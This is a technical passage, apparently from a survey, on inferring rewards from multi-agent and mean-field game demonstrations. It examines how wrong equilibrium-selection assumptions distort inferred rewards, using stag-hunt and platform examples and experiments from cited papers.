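Suppose everyone is on platform A. A is worth *m* to each user, where *m* is the share of people on A, and B is worth *b*(1 − *m*). The analyst knows the value of A and wants to infer *b*, whose true value is 2. The population-level method assumes that the crowd couldn't do better elsewhere. Each person gets 1 on A and would get *b* if everyone moved to B, so the method implies that *b* is at most 1, which excludes the true value. MFIRL assumes only that no one would gain by switching alone. A person who did so would get *b* × 0 = 0, so every value of *b* fits.

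A noisy crowd reveals more. At β = 4, a crowd that has settled on A keeps 2.4% of its members on B, and the logistic rule gives

$$0.976\,a-0.024\,b=0.929,$$

where *a* is 1 if the analyst knows A's value. The solution is *b* = 2, but it depends on an exact β. Assuming β = 3.9 gives *b* = 1.0, and assuming β = 4.1 gives about 3.0. If the analyst knows neither platform's value, the equation has many solutions. A maximum-entropy method that starts from zero and climbs the likelihood returns *a* = 0.95 and *b* = −0.02, so B appears to get slightly worse as people join it.

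| Method | What it assumes about people | Inferred *c* (true value 2) | Inferred *b* (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-level | They maximize the average reward | 1 | At most 1 |
| MFIRL | Each best-responds to the crowd | 2 | Any value |
| Maximum entropy, β and *a* known | Each responds noisily to the crowd | 2 | 2, from the noisy crowd |

The individual-level methods have trouble estimating *b* because the record shows only one split of users between A and B. Flexible reward models don't help, because a reward that makes A worth 0.93 more than B regardless of the crowd explains the noisy record as well as the true reward does. Ramponi and colleagues point out that imitation in this setting doesn't require learning how rewards depend on the crowd. But someone who wants to know whether users would be better off moving to B together does need to learn that dependence. A record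 that also covered a period when many people used B would help.

### When the crowd changes where people end up

Ramponi and colleagues study imitation, in which the learner copies the crowd's policy without inferring a reward. They measure success by the Nash imitation gap, which is the Nash gap when everyone follows the copied policy. If the crowd affects only rewards, copying is about as easy as with a single agent, and the bound on the gap grows with the square of the number of steps *H*.

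If the crowd also affects transitions, errors can compound. A few people in the wrong place change how everyone else moves, which puts more people in the wrong place. The bound then contains the factor (1 + *L*_P)^*H*, where *L*_P measures how strongly transitions depend on the crowd and *H* is the number of steps. This factor is about 14,000 for *L*_P = 0.1 and *H* = 100. It also appears when the learner trains inside the recorded crowd, as in MFIRL and MF-AIRL. Ramponi and colleagues have no matching lower bound, so the error may grow more slowly than the bound suggests.

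They illustrate the problem with a game in which everyone starts in a safe state. A wrong action leads to a permanent trap, where a person loses 1 per step. The more people are trapped, the more likely it is that even the right action leads there. The demonstrators never err, so the trap stays empty. Suppose a copied policy errs 1% of the time over 50 steps, and the chance of being pulled in equals the share of people already trapped. By their formulas, one person using the copied policy among the demonstrators would lose 10.5 on average, while if everyone used it, each would lose 43.6.

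They report the second kind of loss as the Nash imitation gap, but their definition compares the copier with one person who never errs *in the same crowd*, and that person falls into the trap almost as quickly. By my calculation the true gap is only about 0.19. The copied policy is therefore close to an equilibrium, but one that is far worse for everyone than the demonstrators' equilibrium. A small Nash gap doesn't rule this out. In a stag hunt, hunters who always choose hare are also in equilibrium, though they would all do better if they all chose stag.

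As a remedy, Ramponi and colleagues propose comparing the recorded crowd with the crowd that the learner's own policy produces. The bound then grows only with the square of *H*. As in the population-level method, the learner has to solve a control problem for the whole crowd, but it does so only to match the recorded crowd and doesn't assume that the demonstrators were a team. Ramponi and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

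### Partly selfish crowds and public signals

The analyst can try to infer where the crowd lies between selfish and team-optimal behavior instead of assuming one of them in advance. Suppose each driver gives weight α to the delay they cause others, so that α = 0 is selfish and α = 1 matches the controller. Drivers then split so that *cx*(1 + α) = 1. From the even split, the analyst can infer only that *c*(1 + α) = 2. Changing the wide road's travel time doesn't separate *c* from α, so the analyst has to measure the delay directly.

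Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, prove that this kind of separation is possible in a model where a regulator sets, and therefore knows, the cost that depends on the crowd. In equilibrium, each person's effort is a linear function of their state. The slope determines their private cost of labor and, given that cost, the intercept determines their altruism. In a simulation with 100 people, the method recovered the labor cost to within a billionth and the altruism level accurately. The simulated people followed the linear rule exactly, which real people wouldn't do. The proof that the equilibrium is unique covers only short time horizons.

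*Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) explicitly assumes that agents act as a team, and applies this assumption to large populations that do cooperate. It describes earlier inverse methods for large populations as covering only non-cooperative games, although the method of Yang and colleagues in effect already assumed cooperation.

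Crowds can also coordinate on a public signal, as when drivers follow public route recommendations. Ramponi and colleagues discuss a method that assumes this kind of equilibrium, called a mean-field correlated equilibrium. The method holds the recorded crowd fixed and imitates the individuals in it. In the platform example, a signal might send everyone to A in half of all weeks and to B in the other half. An analyst who doesn't know about the signal and pools the weeks sees half the users on each platform, concludes that the two are equally good at that split, and infers *b* = 1.

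*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds a hidden variable that lets one model learn from crowds with different, unlabeled objectives. This variable could separate the two kinds of week, but it would attribute the difference to users' objectives, although these stay the same every week and only the signal changes.

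## Demonstrations that mix several equilibria

The analyst of the two platforms went wrong by pooling weeks in which users followed different signals, and pooling groups that play different equilibria causes the same problem. Suppose 70% of pairs of hunters always hunt stag and the other 30% always hunt hare. They all have the true payoffs, but the analyst combines their hunts into one record and assumes that it shows a single equilibrium.

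### What one equilibrium makes of two conventions

In the pooled record, both hunters choose stag in 70% of hunts and both choose hare in the other 30%. Like the play of the hunters who went by the weather, this is a correlated equilibrium of the true game. But many methods start from each player's average strategy, which here is to hunt stag 70% of the time. Two hunters who independently followed that strategy would choose different animals in 42% of hunts, and they wouldn't be in a Nash equilibrium. Against such a partner, stag is worth 1.4 on average and hare 1, so a hunter would gain 0.12 per hunt by always choosing stag.

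De Paula and Tang (2020) describe the general problem in *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types*. Choice frequencies estimated from pooled data converge to a mixture of the equilibria, and this mixture generally violates the equations that each equilibrium satisfies.

The table shows the value of a shared stag, *x*, that an analyst would infer from the pooled record if they knew every other payoff. The last column repeats the inference with the two shares swapped.

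| Assumed behavior | Inferred *x*, 70% stag pairs | Inferred *x*, 30% stag pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Team-optimal | 1 | 1 |
| One Nash equilibrium | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, β = 3 | 1.83 | 2.39 |
| LSBRE, β = 3, full likelihood | 2.31 | 1.75 |
| Correlated equilibrium | At least 1 | At least 1 |

The hunters' payoffs are the same in both columns, and only the number of pairs with each convention differs. Only the correlated equilibrium assumption is consistent with the true value, 2, in both columns. Under the Nash assumption, hunting stag and hunting hare must have the same expected payoff, so 0.7*x* = 1 and a stag appears to be worth less when more pairs hunt it. Under LSBRE, an animal appears to be worth more when more pairs hunt it.

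An analyst who knew the payoffs would also estimate β incorrectly. The true payoffs reproduce the average strategy at β ≈ 2.1, so the hunters would look fairly careless, although they never make mistakes.

Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations in their own experiments may contain different equilibria, which makes the rewards harder to recover.

### Noticing that the record is a mixture

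If the analyst knows which hunts belong to which pair, the simplest check is to compare the pairs. *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games* (Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi, 2016) proposes tests of this sort for firms that compete in several markets. The tests check whether choice probabilities, transitions between states and long-run distributions are the same in every market. A rejection means that the data can't be pooled, while a pass is only evidence in favor of pooling.

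Even if each pair appears only once, the record contains a clue. Players who choose independently in a single equilibrium produce uncorrelated choices. For two players with two actions, Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019), in *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*, give the condition to test:

$$\Pr(\text{stag},\text{stag})\,\Pr(\text{hare},\text{hare})=\Pr(\text{stag},\text{hare})\,\Pr(\text{hare},\text{stag}).$$

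In the pooled record the left side is 0.21 and the right side is 0. In an earlier paper, de Paula and Tang showed that the sign of the correlation also reveals how the players affect each other. The correlation is positive here, so the hunters want to match. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) stresses that this result requires the players to share no payoff-relevant information that the researcher can't see.

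That condition can easily fail. If both hunters have seen fresh tracks that the record doesn't mention, they will tend to choose stag together even when every pair follows the same convention. De Paula and Tang's 2020 test deals with this by comparing hunters from different pairs that probably share a convention, such as pairs from the same village. Tracks seen by one pair don't affect another, so a correlation between hunter 1 of one pair and hunter 2 of the other suggests that the data mix several equilibria. The test fails if something unrecorded, such as the weather, affects all the pairs in a village.

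### A hidden label for each recording

Once the analyst suspects a mixture, a natural remedy is to give each recording τ a hidden label *z* and let behavior depend on it:

$$p(\tau)=\sum_z p(z)\,p(\tau\mid z).$$

Each label has its own policy, its own reward, or both. The labels are unobserved, so the method must infer them while it fits the rest of the model. Usually a separate inference model *q*(*z* | τ) estimates the label from the demonstration τ.

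These parts aren't enough on their own. Chen and colleagues, whose method for crowds with unlabeled objectives appeared in the previous section, explain that direct maximum-likelihood training leads their reward model to ignore the label. All the recordings then get the same reward, as if there were no mixture. They counter this by also maximizing the mutual information between the label and the behavior,

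$$I(z;\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid\tau)-\log p(z)\big],$$

which measures how much a recording reveals about its label. For the hunters it is 0.61 if the label determines the convention and 0 if the model ignores the label. The exact quantity is intractable, so the method replaces *p*(*z* | τ) with the inference model's guess.

The use of a latent label to separate mixed demonstrations comes from single-agent imitation learning. *InfoGAIL* (2017) added a mutual-information term linking the label to the trajectories, because ordinary adversarial imitation assumes that all the demonstrations come from one expert. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) used such a term to stop the learner from collapsing to a single mode. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) then made the reward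 depend on the label, so that it can differ, for example, between demonstrations with different goals.

The term encourages any distinction that shows up in behavior, whether or not it relates to equilibria. If there are more labels than equilibria, a model may also separate stag hunters who take the valley path from those who take the ridge.

### Labels for drivers and pilots

Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, add a label to MA-AIRL, the adversarial method that Yu and colleagues built on LSBRE. They wanted to model settings like highways, where the number of agents is large and keeps changing, so a separate reward network for each agent is impractical. All agents share one reward function *r*(*s*, *a*ⁱ | *z*ᵢ), and a continuous label *z*ᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution, accounts for the differences between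 them. Training should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log\int p(z_i)\,\frac{\exp\big(\sum_t r(s_t,a^i_t\mid z_i)\big)}{Z(z_i)}\,dz_i\Big],$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The integral inside the logarithm is hard to compute, so they maximize a lower bound instead. For each agent, the bound is the average over guessed labels of

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a^i_t\mid z_i)-\log Z(z_i)-\log q(z_i\mid\tau_i)+\log p(z_i).$$

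The terms with *r* and *Z* fit the reward to the behavior, given the label. The other two keep the guessed labels close to the normal distribution. (The paper prints the corresponding loss with the opposite sign, which would push them away from it.)

Training alternates between three networks. The inference network predicts a label for each recorded trajectory. The policy generates trajectories, some from random labels and some from the predicted ones. The discriminator, which contains the reward, learns to distinguish both sets from the recorded trajectories. The policy is also penalized by the squared distance between a recorded trajectory and the one it generates from that trajectory's predicted label. This ties the label to behavior, because the penalty would be large if the label carried no information.

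Gruver and colleagues tested the method on drone recordings of German highways and on aircraft trajectories near airports. The table gives the distance between sampled and real trajectories.

| Data | Average distance, no label | Average distance, label | Final distance, no label | Final distance, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5.03 m | 4.93 m | 5.68 m | 5.61 m |
| Airspace | 670 m | 596 m | 808 m | 785 m |

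The label reduced the average distance by 11% for aircraft but only 2% for cars. The paper reports no variation between training runs, so the gain for cars may be noise. The true rewards of real drivers and pilots are unknown, so the learned rewards can't be checked against them. The evidence about rewards is a plot that seems to show a driver's wish to change lanes.

Each agent in this model draws its label independently, which suits drivers with different goals but not pairs that share a convention. If 70% of hunters draw a stag label and 30% a hare label, new pairs will still choose different animals in 42% of hunts, the same rate as under the average strategies.

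### Labels for groups and for moments

A label can represent a convention only if the whole group shares it. This is true in Chen and colleagues' model, where each label value has a separate mean-field game with its own policy, reward and crowd, and the crowd is in equilibrium with itself. The model fits their motivating example less well. Taxi drivers with different preferences work in the same city, but each driver in the model interacts only with a crowd that has the same label.

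Team members may also change their plans midway or fail to agree on one. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022) describes Alice and Rob, who must carry boxes together to a flag. If Alice heads for the top-left box and Rob for the bottom-left one, their behavior needn't be an equilibrium, and a single label for the pair would be inaccurate.

Seo and Unhelkar (2025), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, model each team member as having a hidden subtask that can change at every step. One policy chooses the next subtask from the current subtask and what the member sees, and another chooses actions to carry it out. Their algorithm, DTIL, finds the most probable sequence of subtasks for each demonstration, updates both policies to match the demonstrated behavior, and repeats. DTIL learns policies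 without inferring explicit rewards.

Seo and Unhelkar compared DTIL with a simpler method that imitates each team member separately, without subtasks. In three of four team tasks, the simpler method scored about as well. They point out that a high score doesn't show that a method has captured the different ways of working, since it may have learned only one good way. So they also measured how often the model identified the true subtask. With 20% of the subtasks labeled by hand, DTIL was right 57% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% to 50% for guessing. Without labels, there is no way to tell which learned value stands for which subtask, and several solutions can fit the same demonstrations.

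### One reward with two equilibria, or two rewards?

Even a perfectly sorted record doesn't show why the groups differ. All the hunters may have the true payoffs, with different pairs settling on different equilibria, or the pairs may have different tastes. Suppose that, whatever their partners do, members of stag pairs get 2 from hunting stag and 1 from hunting hare, while members of hare pairs get 0 from stag and 1 from hare. Each kind of pair then has only one equilibrium, but the pooled record is exactly the same, so more recordings of the same kind can't distinguish the two explanations.

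The design of the method usually settles it instead. In Gruver and colleagues' model the reward depends on the state, the label and the player's own action, so in a one-shot hunt it can only represent tastes. A model with one shared reward and a separate policy for each label would represent conventions. The two explanations predict different things once something changes:

| What happens | Same payoffs, two conventions | Different tastes |
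|---|---|---|
| A stag hunter and a hare hunter form a new pair | They come to hunt the same animal | Each keeps to their own animal |
| A pair switches animals, though nothing else has changed | Possible | Both hunters' tastes must have changed |
| Stag hunters pay a charge of 1.5 for a while | Stag pairs switch to hare and stay there | Stag pairs switch to hare, then return |

The temporary charge is the most informative of these. While it lasts, a shared stag is worth 0.5, less than a hare, so both explanations predict that the hunters switch to hare. After it ends, hunters with the true payoffs stay at (hare, hare), but hunters who simply like stag go back to it. The test assumes that the hunters can't agree to return to stag together.

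Without an experiment, the analyst needs natural variation that serves the same purpose. Aguirregabiria and Mira work out the conditions for this in games where players have private information. Their example is a classroom where students work harder if their classmates do, so one class may end up with high effort and another with low effort, even with identical teachers and resources. They use an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects one player's payoffs but not the others'. For instance, one hunter's bad knee makes chasing stags harder for that hunter alone. If the partner also hunts stag less often, the partner's payoff from hunting stag must depend on having company, which contradicts the taste explanation.

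Their procedure separates the record by hidden label, uses the exclusion restriction to recover the payoffs under each label, and then compares the payoffs. Two labels represent different equilibria of the same game if their payoffs match, and different games otherwise. In one illustration, seven labels have only four distinct sets of payoffs, so the variation comes partly from payoffs and partly from equilibrium selection.

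Separating the labels takes more data than the two hunters provide. With two actions each, three players are enough to separate two labels and five are enough for four, but a single choice by each of two players generally isn't enough. Several hunts by the same pair could replace the extra players if the pair keeps to its convention. The analyst must also know the distribution of the players' private payoff shocks, much as one must know β in a logistic model.

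The procedure sorts the recordings separately for each value of the excluded variable, so the analyst also has to decide which label among pairs with a bad knee corresponds to which label among healthy pairs. In a numerical example with three players, one player's true payoffs were 6, 2, 2 and −1, depending on what the other two did. With half the labels swapped, the estimates were −15.1, 11.1, 8.1 and −4.1. A swap does no harm if all the labels have the same payoffs, but the analyst is trying to find out whether they do. One solution is to assume that the same label is the most common at every value of the excluded variable.

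### Inferring the convention when the rewards are known

Robots often face the opposite problem. They know roughly what people want but not which equilibrium those people have settled on. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, study a robot that moves among people who want to reach their goals without collisions. When two people's paths cross, there are two equilibria, depending on who goes first, and whoever goes first does slightly better. With three people, Peters and colleagues found eight equilibria. In two of them everyone circles the middle, either clockwise or counterclockwise, and the other six correspond to the possible orders of crossing.

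They assume that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium through cues the robot can't read, and that the robot has to adapt. The robot starts a solver from many random strategies, and each solution becomes a hypothesis about the equilibrium. At every step it re-solves each hypothesis from the previous solution, predicts where everyone will be, and gives more weight to hypotheses whose predictions were close. It then plays its own part in the most probable equilibrium rather than averaging the hypotheses, because the average of several equilibria is usually not something a person would do.

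In 100 simulations with three players, this reduced the prediction error during the part of the motion where people resolve conflicts. When the robot was one of the players, everyone's costs were lower than with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random. Solving for one equilibrium took about 50 milliseconds from scratch and under 2 when starting from the previous solution. With five players, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, too slow for a robot that replans every tenth of a second. The same solver generated the simulated people's behavior. Peters and colleagues also note that the robot can infer only equilibria that at least one of its starting points leads to.

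A newcomer who knows the hunters' payoffs could use the same reasoning. Suppose 70% of possible partners follow the noisy stag convention at β = 3 and 30% follow the noisy hare one. Seeing a partner choose hare once raises the probability that the partner follows the hare convention from 30% to 85%, and a second hare choice raises it to 99%. Peters and colleagues suggest extending the method to people who switch equilibria, which would let the newcomer notice if the partner later changed convention.

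They also suggest inferring people's objectives in the same way. Each hypothesis would then combine some payoffs with an equilibrium, and the analyst would need to say how likely each equilibrium is under those payoffs. The analyst could estimate this by counting how many of the solver's starting points lead to each equilibrium, but that brings back a selection assumption. Suppose the starting probabilities of stag are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The solver from the earlier stag hunt example returns (stag, stag) when stag starts out as the better choice, which is true for a share 1 − 1/*x* of its starting points. If 70% of pairs in the record hunt stag, the analyst would then infer that a shared stag is worth 3.3.

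## Experiments that change the assumed solution concept

The stag hunt calculations show that a wrong selection assumption can distort an inferred reward, but not how often or how badly this happens in practice. To measure that, an experimenter would need a game with known rewards and several equilibria, and players who have settled on a known equilibrium. The experimenter would infer rewards from the same record of play using several methods, each assuming a different equilibrium, and then repeat this with records of the other equilibria. The scores that matter are how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones, how well they predict behavior, and how well a player trained on them does against others.

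None of the experiments below does all of this, so there is little direct evidence on wrong equilibrium selection. Ziebart and colleagues came close when they used each of seven equilibria to predict the other six, but they gave the predictors the payoffs. Chen and colleagues tested two methods on both Nash and team-optimal crowds, but in different games.

### Grid games in which each method gets its own equilibrium

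Lin and colleagues tested the team method on two grid games as part of a larger comparison. In both games, two agents walk home one step at a time, and each gets a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted so that arriving early is better. If both try to enter the same cell, they bounce back. The agents have different homes in game 1 and share one in game 2, where barriers also make some moves fail half the time.

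For each of four equilibria, Lin and colleagues trained a pair of agents to play it. They then gave the agents' exact strategies to three methods: the inverse method that assumes that equilibrium; Reddy and colleagues' decentralized method, which assumes only that the agents play some Nash equilibrium; and a single-agent method that treats the second player as part of the environment. The table shows the error in the inferred rewards, after the rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for game 1 and then game 2.

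| Equilibrium the agents played | Method that assumes it | Decentralized Nash | Single-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team-optimal | 0.0015, 0.0002 | 0.104, 0.106 | 0.061, 0.060 |
| Coordination | 0.026, 0.026 | 0.085, 0.083 | 0.409, 0.319 |
| Utilitarian correlated | 0.0013, 0.0000 | 0.089, 0.083 | 0.287, 0.311 |
| Utilitarian Nash | 0, 0 | 0.104, 0.103 | 0.271, 0.283 |

The matched method performed best every time, but the table does not test equilibrium selection, because Lin and colleagues did not run the coordination method on demonstrations of team-optimal play or the utilitarian Nash method on demonstrations of a worse Nash equilibrium. They also changed the game to suit the coordination assumption, so that in that row neither agent gets a reward unless both arrive home at the same time.

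The last row is the most informative because the utilitarian Nash program and the decentralized method impose the same Nash inequalities and differ only in how they choose among the feasible rewards. That difference alone reduced the error from 0.104 to 0. But the utilitarian program also had tuned penalties, so the assumption about the best equilibrium may explain only part of the reduction. The decentralized method had nearly the same error for utilitarian Nash play as for team-optimal play, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

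For the team-optimal case, they also had an agent learn a strategy from each set of inferred rewards and play it with a partner who kept to the original strategy. In game 1, the team method's reward error was about 70 times smaller than the decentralized method's, but its mean squared shortfall in total value was only half as large (0.099 against 0.197), so a small reward error can still lead to a noticeable loss in play. In game 2, the shortfalls were 0.00025 for the team method and 0.202 for the decentralized method.

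### Filling in missing observations

All of these methods need the players' strategies in every state. To test how much missing strategies matter, Lin and colleagues removed some of the 72 states of game 1 from the utilitarian Nash record and assumed that both agents moved at random in those states.

| States missing | Reward error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.116 |
| 15 | 0.117 |

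With one state missing, the error was almost half as large as with 15 missing. Each random strategy invented for a missing state adds false equations, as one wrongly recorded stag did in the example of the hunters. With ten states missing, the method with the correct selection assumption did slightly worse than the decentralized method with a complete record.

### Soccer against players with other rewards

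Lin and colleagues computed minimax strategies for the soccer game from the zero-sum section, in which a collision exchanges the ball with probability 0.6. They then inferred rewards under four assumptions: an adversarial equilibrium (neither player is worse off when the other deviates), a zero-sum game, some Nash equilibrium, and a single agent facing a fixed environment.

Player C used the adversarial rewards, and its opponents used the other rewards or the true ones. Each player computed a minimax strategy from its own rewards. They played 5,000 rounds per case at exchange probabilities of 0, 0.4 and 1. The table gives C's wins and losses as percentages of all rounds, and the rest were ties. In both halves, the prior includes the structure described earlier, such as a shot's value depending only on where the shooter stands.

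| Prior guess about rewards | Opponent's rewards | Exchange 0 | Exchange 0.4 | Exchange 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having the ball is good | True | 42.9 / 50.2 | 20.4 / 25.5 | 20.5 / 38.2 |
| | Zero-sum | 43.1 / 50.1 | 22.8 / 28.9 | 32.3 / 36.4 |
| | Decentralized Nash | 50.0 / 0 | 27.1 / 0 | 25.4 / 0 |
| | Single-agent | 50.1 / 0 | 25.1 / 0 | 24.8 / 0 |
| Exact goals, unknown scoring chances | True | 50.1 / 49.9 | 25.3 / 24.8 | 25.0 / 24.8 |
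| | Zero-sum | 50.1 / 49.9 | 25.3 / 25.1 | 24.9 / 25.1 |
| | Decentralized Nash | 49.9 / 0 | 24.9 / 0 | 26.1 / 0 |
| | Single-agent | 50.1 / 0 | 25.8 / 0 | 25.3 / 0 |

With a good prior, C played evenly against an opponent who knew the true rewards. With a poor one, C lost to the zero-sum player by 4 to 7 percentage points. Over 5,000 rounds, chance alone would produce a gap of only about one point, so the weaker adversarial assumption does hurt performance when the analyst knows little about the game. With the poor prior and without the structure, C won no games against anyone and lost 58% of its games against the true-reward player at an exchange probability of 1.

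The decentralized player won no games in any of the 18 cases (six priors and three exchange probabilities). This isn't a clean test of the Nash assumption, which is true here. The adversarial and zero-sum methods started from a prior that contained information about the ball and the goals, while the decentralized method had only a penalty that favors sparse rewards. In addition, minimax players often mix their actions, which leaves the decentralized method with no margin to maximize.

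*Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning* tested the zero-sum and single-agent methods against each other in 2014. It also used 5,000 rounds per case but left out ties, so the table shows the zero-sum player's share of decided games.

| Prior, with structure | Exchange 0 | Exchange 0.6 | Exchange 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the ball is good | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rough idea of where the goals are | 77.1% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
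| Exact goals | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two players would win equally often if both knew the true rewards. A single-agent reward averages over the opponent's recorded actions, so it can't distinguish the opponent's shot from a dribble. Oddly, though, the single-agent player did best with the middling prior and won nothing with the best one. The 100% figures may also come from a minority of the rounds, because about three quarters of such games in the later simulations ended in ties unless the exchange probability was 0.

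Neither soccer experiment can show the effect of assuming the wrong equilibrium, because the true game is zero-sum and its equilibria are interchangeable. The win rates measure how useful each method's rewards are, and they depend on the prior as much as on the solution concept.

### Drivers who plan ahead and drivers who react

In games that unfold over time, the choice of equilibrium concept also determines what information players act on. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a whole sequence of moves at the start and takes the others' sequences as fixed. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each player responds to the current state, and the strategies must be in equilibrium from every state that could arise.

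*Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu et al., 2023) gives an example of a game with exactly one open-loop equilibrium and exactly one feedback equilibrium, where the two differ. Player 1 wants player 2 to end up at the origin, player 2 wants to catch player 1, and moving adds to each player's cost. In the open-loop version, player 1 takes player 2's path as given, so moving would only add to player 1's cost and player 1 stands still. In the feedback version, player 2 follows player 1, so player 1 has a reason to move and lead player 2 toward the origin.

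This difference carries over to the inferred costs. In the main test, a lead car's goal is to get a second car into a particular lane. The lead car's cost puts a weight of 8 on the second car's lane and 0 on its own. An open-loop model can't estimate the 8, because in that model nothing the lead car does affects the second car's path. It has to explain the lead car's steering by a preference about its own lane, which the lead car doesn't have.

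Li and colleagues simulated feedback play for 40 time steps and made ten noisy recordings at each of ten noise levels. In one condition the analyst saw everything, and in another the analyst saw no speeds and nothing from steps 11 to 19. They then inferred costs with their own feedback method and with an open-loop method. On average, the feedback method's costs led to trajectories closer to the true ones, including from starting positions that were not in the data. The feedback method also did better in a three-car version where one driver has to avoid a collision. Li and colleagues report these results as plots, without error figures in the text.

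This experiment does test a wrong solution concept, but only in one direction. The simulated drivers always played the feedback equilibrium, and the scores came from computing feedback play under both sets of costs. An open-loop method might do better on open-loop drivers. Assuming the right concept also doesn't guarantee recovering the right costs. Li and colleagues prove that two cost functions can differ by more than scale and still produce identical feedback play from every starting point.

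Bergerson describes another comparison, in which researchers simulated two players balancing a ball on a beam and inferred their costs by maximum entropy under a Pareto-efficient cooperative solution, open-loop Nash and feedback Nash. The cooperative version was robust to noisy measurements, while both Nash versions performed worse once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 decibels. The result shows how noise affects inference under each concept, but not what happens when the analyst assumes a different concept from the one the players follow.

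### Who leads and who follows

The players' roles can also be part of the solution concept. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to an action, and the other sees it and responds. In *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2023) infer which of two agents is the leader. Their method assumes the agents' costs are known. It tracks hypotheses about the state and the leader, and gives more weight to those whose predicted motion matches what the agents do.

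In simulated driving, the method's inferences matched ordinary expectations about right of way. When one car follows another, it infers that the front car leads, and during overtaking the probability of being the leader shifts to the passing car. The authors warn that simple cues can mislead, since a tailgating driver may seem to be in charge while the driver in front slows down, confident that the tailgater won't risk a crash. Peters and colleagues add that leader-follower models have produced undesirably aggressive leaders in robot planning.

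In the stag hunt, assuming a leader is as restrictive as assuming a team. If a shared stag is worth more than a hare, a follower who sees the leader go after a stag will join in. An analyst who assumes a leader and sees both hunters always choose hare must conclude that *x*, the value of a shared stag, is at most 1. Khan and Fridovich-Keil infer which player leads when the costs are already known, so their experiments don't test for this kind of error in inferred rewards.

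### People whose payoffs the experimenter chose

Simulated players follow whatever equilibrium their algorithm computes. People may not reach one at all, and researchers can check inferences about people only if they know what those people were paid. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) uses such data from 120 people who bid for advertising slots in groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. Every bidder had an assigned value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, and the researchers tried to recover these values from the bids in the second half of the session.

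Half the groups used an auction rule called VCG, under which bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. The other half used the generalized second-price rule (GSP), which has several equilibria. One established method for GSP, proposed by Varian in 2007, makes an explicit selection assumption that bidders reach the equilibrium that gives the same prices as VCG. Another, by Athey and Nekipelov, assumes that each bidder responds optimally to the distribution of the others' bids.

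Nisan and Noti compared these with a method that assumes only that bidders have low regret. A bidder's regret is how much more they would have earned by always making the best single bid, with everyone else's bids unchanged. The method tries each possible value and picks the one that minimizes the bidder's regret. Players in any Nash or correlated equilibrium have no regret, so this assumption covers all of those equilibria without choosing one.

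Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, then refined the idea. People make mistakes, so the 2016 paper had also tried averaging over all candidate values θ, with weights inversely proportional to regret, and found that this significantly improved accuracy. The refined method uses weights that fall exponentially as regret rises:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_\theta \theta\, e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{regret}(\theta)}}{\sum_\theta e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{regret}(\theta)}}.$$

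Here λ measures how strongly people avoid regret. The table shows the results for the GSP auctions. The bottom row, which is not from either paper, gives the error from ignoring the bids and guessing 33, the average value, for everyone.

| Assumption | Relative error (2016) | Error in coins (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with VCG prices | 30.6% | 9.7 |
| Best response to the others' bids | 28.9% | 9.9 |
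| Lowest regret | 25.5% | 8.0 |
| Average with exponential weights | not tested in this form | 5.1 |
| Always guess 33 | 30.7% | 8.5 |

The method with the explicit selection assumption did no better than the constant guess on the first measure and worse on the second. The lowest-regret method did significantly better than the explicit-selection method, but not significantly better than the best-response method. The weighted average did far better than any constant guess could, so its pull toward the middle of the range can't fully explain its performance.

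However, the bidders kept changing their bids, more and more often as the session went on, rather than settling on the wrong equilibrium. Only 13.3% of the auctions satisfied the conditions of the assumed equilibrium without adjusting the bids. Bidders with low values also bid too much. The lowest type lost more than half of what it could have earned, while the highest lost under 6%. All the methods overestimated the low values, and under VCG, where there is no real selection problem, the average bid and the lowest-regret method were equally accurate (both had errors of 23.4%). These experiments show that assuming an equilibrium reduces accuracy when people haven't reached one.

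The later paper also used 108 laboratory sessions of two-player games run by Selten and Chmura, in which groups of eight people played for 200 rounds. Nisan and Noti hid one payoff at a time and estimated it from how often people chose each action. In one session, where the hidden payoff was 10, the Nash assumption gave 13.7, lowest regret gave 13, and the weighted average gave 10.2. Over all sessions, the errors were 3.41, 3.25 and 2.29, respectively. Each of the 12 games had only one equilibrium, so none could test equilibrium selection.

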